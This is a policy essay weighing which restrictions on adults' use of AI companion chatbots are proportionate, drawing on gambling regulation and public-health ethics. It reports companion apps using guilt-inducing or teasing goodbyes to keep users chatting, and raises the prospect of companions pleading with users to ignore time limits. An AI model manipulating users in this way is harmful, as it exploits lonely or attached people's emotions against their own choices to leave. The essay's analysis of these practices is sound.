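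A mandatory limit on chatting with AI is harder to justify than one on gambling. Dutch gambling companies can lift the limit for customers who can afford their losses, and they can check customers' income. To make the same exception for an adult who talks to an AI partner for five hours a day, a company would have to ask about their job, marriage and friends to find out whether the habit was harming the rest of their life.

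Self-exclusion suits people who have decided to leave but can't stick to it, such as the 20-year-old who kept returning to Kindroid. It would fail if he could download another companion app the same evening. A register like Sweden's for gambling would stop him from switching to another licensed app, but every chatbot would have to identify its users and check them against a list of people who struggle with AI relationships. It could also block him from ChatGPT, which he may need for work. A better version would let him block romance and role-play on his own accounts for six months and still use them for everything else.

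A company should use cooling-off periods only for decisions that the user may regret. A user might have to wait a week before lifting a self-imposed ban or a day before buying a lifetime subscription. Users should be able to leave at once, though the company could keep a deleted companion recoverable for a month in case they change their minds.

Product design is the most promising of these measures. A manipulative goodbye, like a banknote slot on a gambling machine, makes it easier to carry on without a fresh decision, and few adults would miss it. Interviews with users of AI companions point to other faults worth fixing. The most pervasive harm reported in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing material that users had neither initiated nor wanted. The second type of harm came from the safety mechanisms themselves, so companies have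 to test whether a new safeguard makes their product safer.

Participants in the same study described the risks they faced but admitted that they were unable or unwilling to act on them. More warnings are unlikely to help people who already know the risks. They may need support to leave, such as a counsellor who won't laugh at them or contact with others who have left. *Frictionless Love* recommends prompts to reflect and encouragement to meet people offline, but did not test either. Public Health Scotland concluded that a measure that works for the population does not replace treatment for dependent drinkers, and the same probably applies here.

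### Where the comparison breaks down

Gamblers would nearly always prefer to lose less money, so regulators can treat a fall in losses as a success. Time with a chatbot is harder to judge, because an hour that one person wastes may be the best part of a widow's day. If a limit on AI companions halved her use, researchers couldn't tell from that figure whether she had overcome a bad habit or lost a companion she valued. They therefore need to ask users whether their lives improved, as well as count their hours. Drug workers who ask what a drug does for someone before trying to change how they use it are a better model for this than gambling regulators.

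Nobody knows how much AI companionship is safe. Holmes and colleagues could divide drinkers at 14 units a week because a unit is a fixed amount of alcohol. An hour of chat varies much more. It might be spent on a recipe, a love scene or a confession, and it might replace sleep, television or time with a spouse. The UK trial varied the warmth of short daily conversations, not their length. A legal maximum of two hours for adults would therefore be a guess.

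Unlike alcohol, a chatbot can also argue with the user about a limit. Nguyen and colleagues found some users who were distressed because their companion seemed to give them too little attention, and others who worried about whether they had done enough to return its care. To such users, a time limit may feel like abandoning a friend, and the company that sets the limit could also have the companion plead with them to ignore it. A rule on time limits therefore has to cover what the companion says when time runs out. A companion's ability to talk could also make a limit gentler, since one that says goodnight at eleven because the user asked it to might be easier to leave than a locked screen.

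In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari doubt that people can meaningfully consent to something so seductive, especially when for many "the alternative is nothing at all". But taking it away also does more harm when people have no alternative. Harm reduction began with people for whom giving up drugs was not feasible, and offered them services they could use straight away. The equivalent for a lonely man with nobody else to talk to is to make his chatbot safer and help him find company, without making the safer chatbot conditional on his finding it.

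The comparison supports a narrower version of the warning about unregulated suppliers. Most people in Scotland and Norway did not look for other suppliers, but in the Netherlands the few who did seem to have accounted for a large share of the money spent. A company that made its AI partners less affectionate would therefore need to know who left as well as how many. If 95% of accounts stayed open, it might conclude that almost nobody had left, even if the other 5% were its most attached users and had built companions with no crisis safeguards.

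Finally, a chatbot's maker can change it overnight. Street heroin also varies without warning, which is one reason harm reduction services test drugs for the people who take them. A chatbot company, unlike a dealer, can tell its users what has changed. Evaluators face a harder problem, because a companion that passed a safety test in March may be a different product by June. But a chatbot company that finds a dangerous fault can correct it for every user the same day, whereas a distiller can't make a bottle safer after selling it.

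## Which restrictions on adults would pass a test of proportionality?

A loss limit can protect heavy gamblers and still be too restrictive for people who gamble safely, so evidence that a restriction works isn't enough to justify it. Public health officials face this problem when they consider quarantines or compulsory medical tests, and ethicists have developed ways to judge when protecting health justifies limiting liberty.

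### Five conditions

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, set out five conditions that a measure should meet before it overrides people's liberty, privacy or other moral claims:

1. **Effectiveness:** it will probably protect health.
2. **Proportionality:** its probable benefits outweigh all its costs, including lost liberty and privacy.
3. **Necessity:** no less troubling measure would achieve the goal.
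4. **Least infringement:** it restricts people, intrudes on them and discloses their secrets as little as possible.
5. **Public justification:** those responsible explain their reasons to the people affected.

Suppose some tuberculosis patients stop taking their drugs too early. Officials could reward patients for finishing the treatment or detain them until they finish it. Under the third condition, rewards are the default, and anyone who prefers detention has to give good reasons for thinking it necessary, though they don't always have to try rewards first. Some of the ten authors thought "necessity" was too strong a word for this condition.

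A single new fact can change whether a policy passes the test. In the United States, early proposals to make pregnant women take HIV tests failed all five conditions, because doctors had no treatment that could protect the baby. Then researchers found that the drug zidovudine could stop mothers passing on the virus. This made the case for some kind of screening much stronger, and people then debated whether it should be voluntary.

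Childress and colleagues give private bodies more freedom than governments, but still expect them to respect autonomy and privacy and to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o probably fell short on public justification, because the announcement seems to have left out the safety reasons.

### The intervention ladder

The intervention ladder in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) ranks measures by severity, which the five conditions don't do. The higher a measure is on the ladder, the stronger its justification has to be. The table starts at the bottom rung and adds an equivalent for AI companions.

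| Rung | Public health example | Equivalent for AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or only monitor | Track the current situation | Track how many users seem dependent |
| Provide information | Encourage people to eat more vegetables | Explain the risk of dependence |
| Enable choice | Offer a stop-smoking programme | Offer time limits that users can set |
| Change the default | Serve a healthier side dish unless the diner asks for chips | Start with romance switched off |
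| Offer incentives | Give tax breaks for cycling to work | Give a discount for taking a week off |
| Add disincentives | Tax cigarettes | Tax companion subscriptions |
| Restrict choice | Remove unhealthy ingredients from food | Remove sexual role-play |
| Eliminate choice | Isolate people with an infectious disease | Ban AI partners |

Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, argues that the order of the rungs is flawed. A new cycle lane gives people an option and restricts nobody, yet it is higher on the ladder than a leaflet. Taxing smokers is not obviously worse than paying them to quit. Monitoring is also very different from doing nothing, an objection that is especially strong for chatbots. A company can monitor dependence only by examining intimate conversations, and many adults would mind that more than having to turn on a setting for romance.

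More fundamentally, Dawson objects that the ladder ranks measures only by how much they restrict liberty, although the council accepts that fairness and health matter too. He thinks this ranking made it easy for a British government to cite the ladder in support of voluntary deals with industry.

Griffiths and West's *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) challenges the assumption that people have the most autonomy when left alone. They propose a ladder on which measures can increase autonomy as well as reduce it, and argue that some measures increase it even by Mill's standards. A rule that lets someone leave an app without having to argue with it is a good candidate. But a government could easily abuse this idea by claiming that banning AI partners frees people to find human ones. One safeguard is to count a measure as increasing autonomy only if it gives people an option they can decline.

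### Guilt-inducing goodbyes

A law banning companion apps from making users feel guilty for leaving would have a small benefit. In the goodbye experiments, guilt-inducing replies kept people in the chat less than half a minute longer than neutral replies did. But the law would impose almost no burden on someone who has already decided to go.

Five of the six apps in that research used manipulative replies, even though the same experiments suggested that guilt drives customers away. The companies either hadn't noticed this or didn't mind, which weakens the argument that the law is unnecessary because guilt drives customers away.

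A better objection is that some adults want a possessive AI partner. The family law scholar Clare Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, mentions "possessive boyfriend" companions that imitate an abusive partner, and accepts that an adult might choose one. The ban should therefore exempt people who ask for such a character, as long as they can end the scene whenever they like.

Huntington also describes a long dispute over whether the law should address emotional abuse between human partners. Opponents say that such abuse is hard to define and harder to prove, because it happens in private and often leaves no record. Proof is easier with a chatbot, since the company usually has a transcript, but the abuse is still hard to define and the chatbot's replies are hard to control. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, notes that even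 developers can't predict how a chatbot will answer. A fair law would require companies to test for replies that make users feel guilty about saying goodbye and take reasonable steps to prevent them, but it wouldn't fine a company for every such reply.

The ban passes all five conditions if apps can tell a sincere goodbye from a line in a role-play. If they can't, the ban will interrupt role-plays that users are enjoying. An exit button outside the conversation would solve most of this problem, because pressing it is never part of the story. JCOTS recommends a broader "friction-free exit" that also covers deleting an account. That is better than a ban that covers only guilt, which would not stop the teasing goodbye that kept people longest.

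### Periodic reminders

JCOTS would require chatbots to remind all users to take a break every two hours. It was responding partly to SB 796, a bill that Virginia's legislature had sent it to study. The bill would require a permanent label saying that the chatbot is not human, and a pop-up repeating this at login and every 30 minutes. In a three-hour conversation, a user would see the pop-up six times and the break reminder once.

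Reminders are a small burden on users, and they might help someone who is too absorbed to notice the time. This resembles Mill's exception for people who are too absorbed to reflect. But nobody has shown that reminders change how long people talk to a companion. People who dismiss six pop-ups a night may also stop reading them, including one that offers help in a crisis.

No one yet knows whether heavy users do anything differently after seeing a reminder. Until then, a two-hour reminder that users can turn off is a reasonable experiment. The half-hourly pop-up fails the test of least infringement because the permanent label already gives the same information without interrupting anyone. JCOTS also suggests showing people a summary of their use at the end of each session, which would interrupt them less than a reminder during it.

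### Limits that users set themselves

Huntington notes that American civil law on partner violence generally lets survivors decide whether to seek the state's protection and when to end it. Limits that users set themselves give them similar control. Such a limit overrides nobody's choice at the time it is set, so a law requiring companies to offer these limits imposes little that needs justifying beyond a modest cost to the companies.

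The case against these limits is that they may not achieve much. Prompting new customers of a gambling site to set a deposit limit did not reduce their losses, and the people who most need a limit may never set one.

A limit gives more protection if it still holds when the user wants to break it. A midnight limit that a man can cancel with one tap is only a reminder, while one he can't cancel until morning holds him to a decision he made when he was thinking more clearly. But he might have a good reason to want company that night, such as a panic attack, so a locked limit should still let him reach crisis support and ordinary help.

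A time limit that the law imposes on everyone is much harder to defend. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, suggests time limits partly because an AI system's safeguards can become unreliable in long conversations, a weakness OpenAI has acknowledged in ChatGPT. Unreliable safeguards are a better reason for a limit than a guess about how many hours of companionship are healthy. But they support a limit only if companies can neither fix them nor have a second system check long conversations.

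### Screening for over-reliance

Childress and colleagues prefer measures aimed at the people who need them over measures that affect everyone, if both would achieve the goal. SB 796 follows this approach by requiring companies to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk to them. Whether companies could do this fairly depends on how many users they would wrongly identify.

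Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are over-reliant on it. That percentage matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of over-reliant users (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Both detector figures are assumptions, and they are probably generous for something as hard to define as over-reliance.

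| | Over-reliant | Not over-reliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really over-reliant is:

1,350 ÷ 11,335 = 0.119, or about 12%

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary users, but there are so many of them that they make up 88% of the people it flags.

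If the company locked all 11,335 flagged users out of their companions, it would wrongly shut out about 7.4 people for each over-reliant person it reached. The lockout could do more good than harm only if it helped each over-reliant user at least 7.4 times as much as it hurt each of the others. No study has shown that a lockout would help over-reliant users, and people who lost companions in earlier changes often grieved. Even a correct flag would not justify a lockout, because a person can rely heavily on a chatbot and still be competent to choose it.

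A gentle question is much easier to justify. The assistant might say, "You've mentioned a few times that you've stopped seeing your friends. Is that how you want things to be?" Most people who were asked would not need the question, but they could answer in a few seconds and carry on. If it helped one in ten of the over-reliant users it reached, 135 people would benefit. The assistant should ask once and accept the answer, because repeating the question every evening would be lecturing.

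The result also depends on who uses the product. If 5% of a companion app's users were over-reliant, the same detector would correctly flag 45,000 people in every million and wrongly flag 9,500, so about 83% of its flags would be correct. A company could also run a second check on everyone the first one flagged. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 92% of the people flagged by both would be over-reliant. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because someone who spends hours writing a love story with a chatbot could easily look dependent to both.

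SB 796 would let Virginia seek up to $50,000 for each violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company facing such penalties might decide that locking a user out is safer for itself than asking the user a question. A law that requires companies to flag users should therefore also limit what they may do to the users they flag.

### Contacting someone when suicide seems imminent

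SB 796 would also require a company to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. The case for this duty is very strong when someone is about to die, because death is irreversible, and even Feinberg would have allowed others to step in. If a man tells his AI girlfriend that he has taken an overdose, few people would want the company to keep that private.

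But alerts could lead to deaths. People may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, and some would stop mentioning suicide if they thought the police might come. The person the company calls could be a violent husband or a parent who doesn't know that their son is gay.

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in screening for over-reliance, because imminent danger is much rarer. If 20 of a million users were in imminent danger in a given week, a detector with the same accuracy would flag 18 of them and about 10,000 other people, so only about one alert in 560 would be correct. A duty to report every automatic flag would fail the test of proportionality and might overwhelm emergency services.

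Emergency contact can pass the test only if a trained person can reliably tell imminent danger from the much more common talk of suicidal thoughts. Signs such as a stated time, a method within reach or an overdose already taken would help. The bill's phrase "a mental health crisis" is too broad because it covers many people who are not about to die, and 24 hours is far too long to wait when someone is in imminent danger.

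Even in a real emergency, the principle of least infringement limits what the company may reveal. Childress and colleagues would have the company disclose only the information needed, and only to the people who need it. An ambulance crew needs to know where the man is and what he has taken, but not that he has an AI girlfriend. Users could also choose a contact in advance, which would reduce the risk of calling the wrong person. JCOTS's own recommendations include referring people to crisis services but leave out the bill's duty to notify emergency services.

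### A ban on romantic companions for all adults

The best argument for a ban is that some of the harm comes from the romance itself rather than from bad design. Claypool argues that a user who falls in love with a chatbot will always be frustrated, because the two can never meet. He counts four suicides that seem to have involved users who struggled with this. If he is right, a chatbot could still be dangerous after its company removed every manipulative reply. A ban would also protect people whom no detector can identify, without requiring anyone to read their messages.

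Some people surely suffer in this way, but many people with AI partners say the relationship is good for them. Four deaths among millions of users are too few to show that romance with a chatbot is dangerous for most. Long-distance couples and people in love with someone unavailable also live with frustration, and nobody proposes to ban their relationships.

A ban would fail several of the conditions on present evidence. Its effectiveness is uncertain because some people would run companions on their own computers, without safeguards, and others would be lonelier. It is not necessary either, since no country has yet tried safer design, easy exits and good crisis support together and found that they weren't enough. Childress and colleagues think hard paternalism is easiest to justify when it prevents a serious risk without threatening a person's core values. Seat belt laws do this, but a ban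 on AI partners would interfere with how people love. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly recommends minimising measures that people find unduly intrusive and that conflict with important personal values.

A ban on romance with chatbots could pass the test if even a well-designed chatbot caused serious harm to a large share of the adults who chose such a relationship. Researchers could begin to find out by recruiting people who want an AI partner and giving a randomly chosen half access immediately and the rest after three months. A clear result could change the argument, as it did for HIV testing in pregnancy. At present, a ban would take away a contented widow's companion because of a harm that nobody has shown she is likely to suffer.

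### Three published proposals

None of the three main proposals here would ban AI partners for adults, and even the strictest would keep them available.

| | Huntington | JCOTS | Claypool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Regulate companions as relationships with unequal power | Regulate risky design in every chatbot | Treat companions as high-risk products |
| Romance for adults | Allowed | Allowed, but off by default | Allowed, with warnings and time limits |
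| Other measures | Crisis messages; standards for therapy chatbots | Easy exit; break reminders; incident reports | No health claims; more power to sue companies |

Huntington points out that the law already regulates close relationships, particularly where one side has power over the other. Someone who sells therapy needs a licence, though a friend who gives advice about depression does not, so Huntington would set standards for chatbots marketed as therapists. For adults who use AI companions, Huntington prefers lighter measures such as warning labels, partly because the state generally stays out of the intimate lives of consenting adults.

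These measures for adults seem too weak for the problem Huntington describes. A warning label does not reduce the company's power to design the companion and profit from the user's attachment. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* quotes Huntington as saying that becoming attached to a chatbot is a greater danger than confusing it with a human, and a label does little about attachment. The same article suggests asking whether a system lets its users detach and whether it has safeguards against coercive intimacy. Rules based on those questions would do more to correct the imbalance of power between company and user, and still leave adults free to have AI partners.

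JCOTS concludes that it makes little sense to separate companion apps from other chatbots that people use for company, so its rules would cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. By default, a chatbot would not flirt, imitate empathy or refer to itself as "I". Adults could turn these features on, but would need an account to use the intimate ones. This would protect people who never wanted a relationship with a chatbot and still let other adults have one.

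However, the default is colder than it needs to be. The UK trial of warm and cold chatbots supports a less affectionate default, but not the coldest one, which left some people feeling worse. Someone who first opens a chatbot after a bereavement will not know that the settings offer a kinder version. A better default would be kind without being romantic, and the app would mention the other options when a user seemed to want them.

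Claypool calls the present market a "reckless experiment" and wants governments to treat AI companions as "high risk", with strict legal duties on the companies. He would ban claims that companions relieve health problems unless regulators had checked the evidence. This ban is easy to defend because it protects buyers without removing anything they want. His proposal to label the products as incapable of real emotion or understanding is more doubtful, because philosophers still disagree about whether an AI could have either. A government could more safely require a label that reads "This is an AI".

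Claypool also relies on evidence too weak to support his conclusion. He cites the MIT and OpenAI trial as a sign that relying on companions can make people lonelier, but its finding about heavy use was only a correlation. He is right that nobody has shown long-term benefits, but nobody has shown long-term harm from ordinary use either.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

With so little evidence, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. On the precautionary view, companies should have to show that their products are safe, and governments may act before the science is settled. JCOTS defends early action by pointing to social media, where companies' voluntary promises mostly failed, research was too slow to provide solutions, and a lack of public data delayed any response. Huntington adds that leaving companions unregulated is not a neutral choice, because it leaves power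 with the companies. She notes in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions* that the law sets rules for therapists before any harm occurs, because therapists have power over their patients.

On the liberal view, anyone who wants to restrict an adult has to justify it. Childress and colleagues place this burden on people who propose coercion, and warn officials against avoiding it by calling every risky choice involuntary or harmful to others. They also suggest checking for consistency across cases. Almost nobody believes loneliness makes a widow unfit to remarry, so it would be inconsistent to say it makes her unfit to choose an AI partner.

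Precaution also applies to restrictions, because their effects are uncertain too. When Chinese companies removed their AI personas and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users were distressed, and nobody had tested whether the changes would leave them better off. Even Public Citizen's model law for minors comes with advice to phase it in, because sudden changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises.

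Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, argue that Mill did not protect all liberties equally. He thought some, such as freedom of conscience, should be absolute, and others deserved a presumption in their favour. But he treated many rules about trade, such as those on hazard labels and adulterated goods, as ordinary questions of public welfare, with no presumption either way. On their reading, Mill gave the strongest protection to choices that shape the course of a person's life.

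A company's interest in teasing customers who are trying to leave is commercial, while a person's choice of partner, even a software one, shapes their life. The two can overlap, because a small change of tone that most ChatGPT users would not notice can feel like a death to someone who loved the old version. The burden of justifying a restriction should therefore depend on what the user stands to lose, even if a legislator calls the rule a product standard.

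Companies should have to show that their designs don't trap or manipulate people, because they wrote the software and hold the records. Anyone who wants to take away an adult's relationship with an AI should have to show that the relationship does serious harm and that milder measures fail. Reminders and cautious defaults need less evidence, if users can change them and somebody checks the results. JCOTS would have companies report harmful incidents and users' complaints, and would review the data after a year. The review should also count adults who lost something they valued, because incident reports are unlikely to include them.
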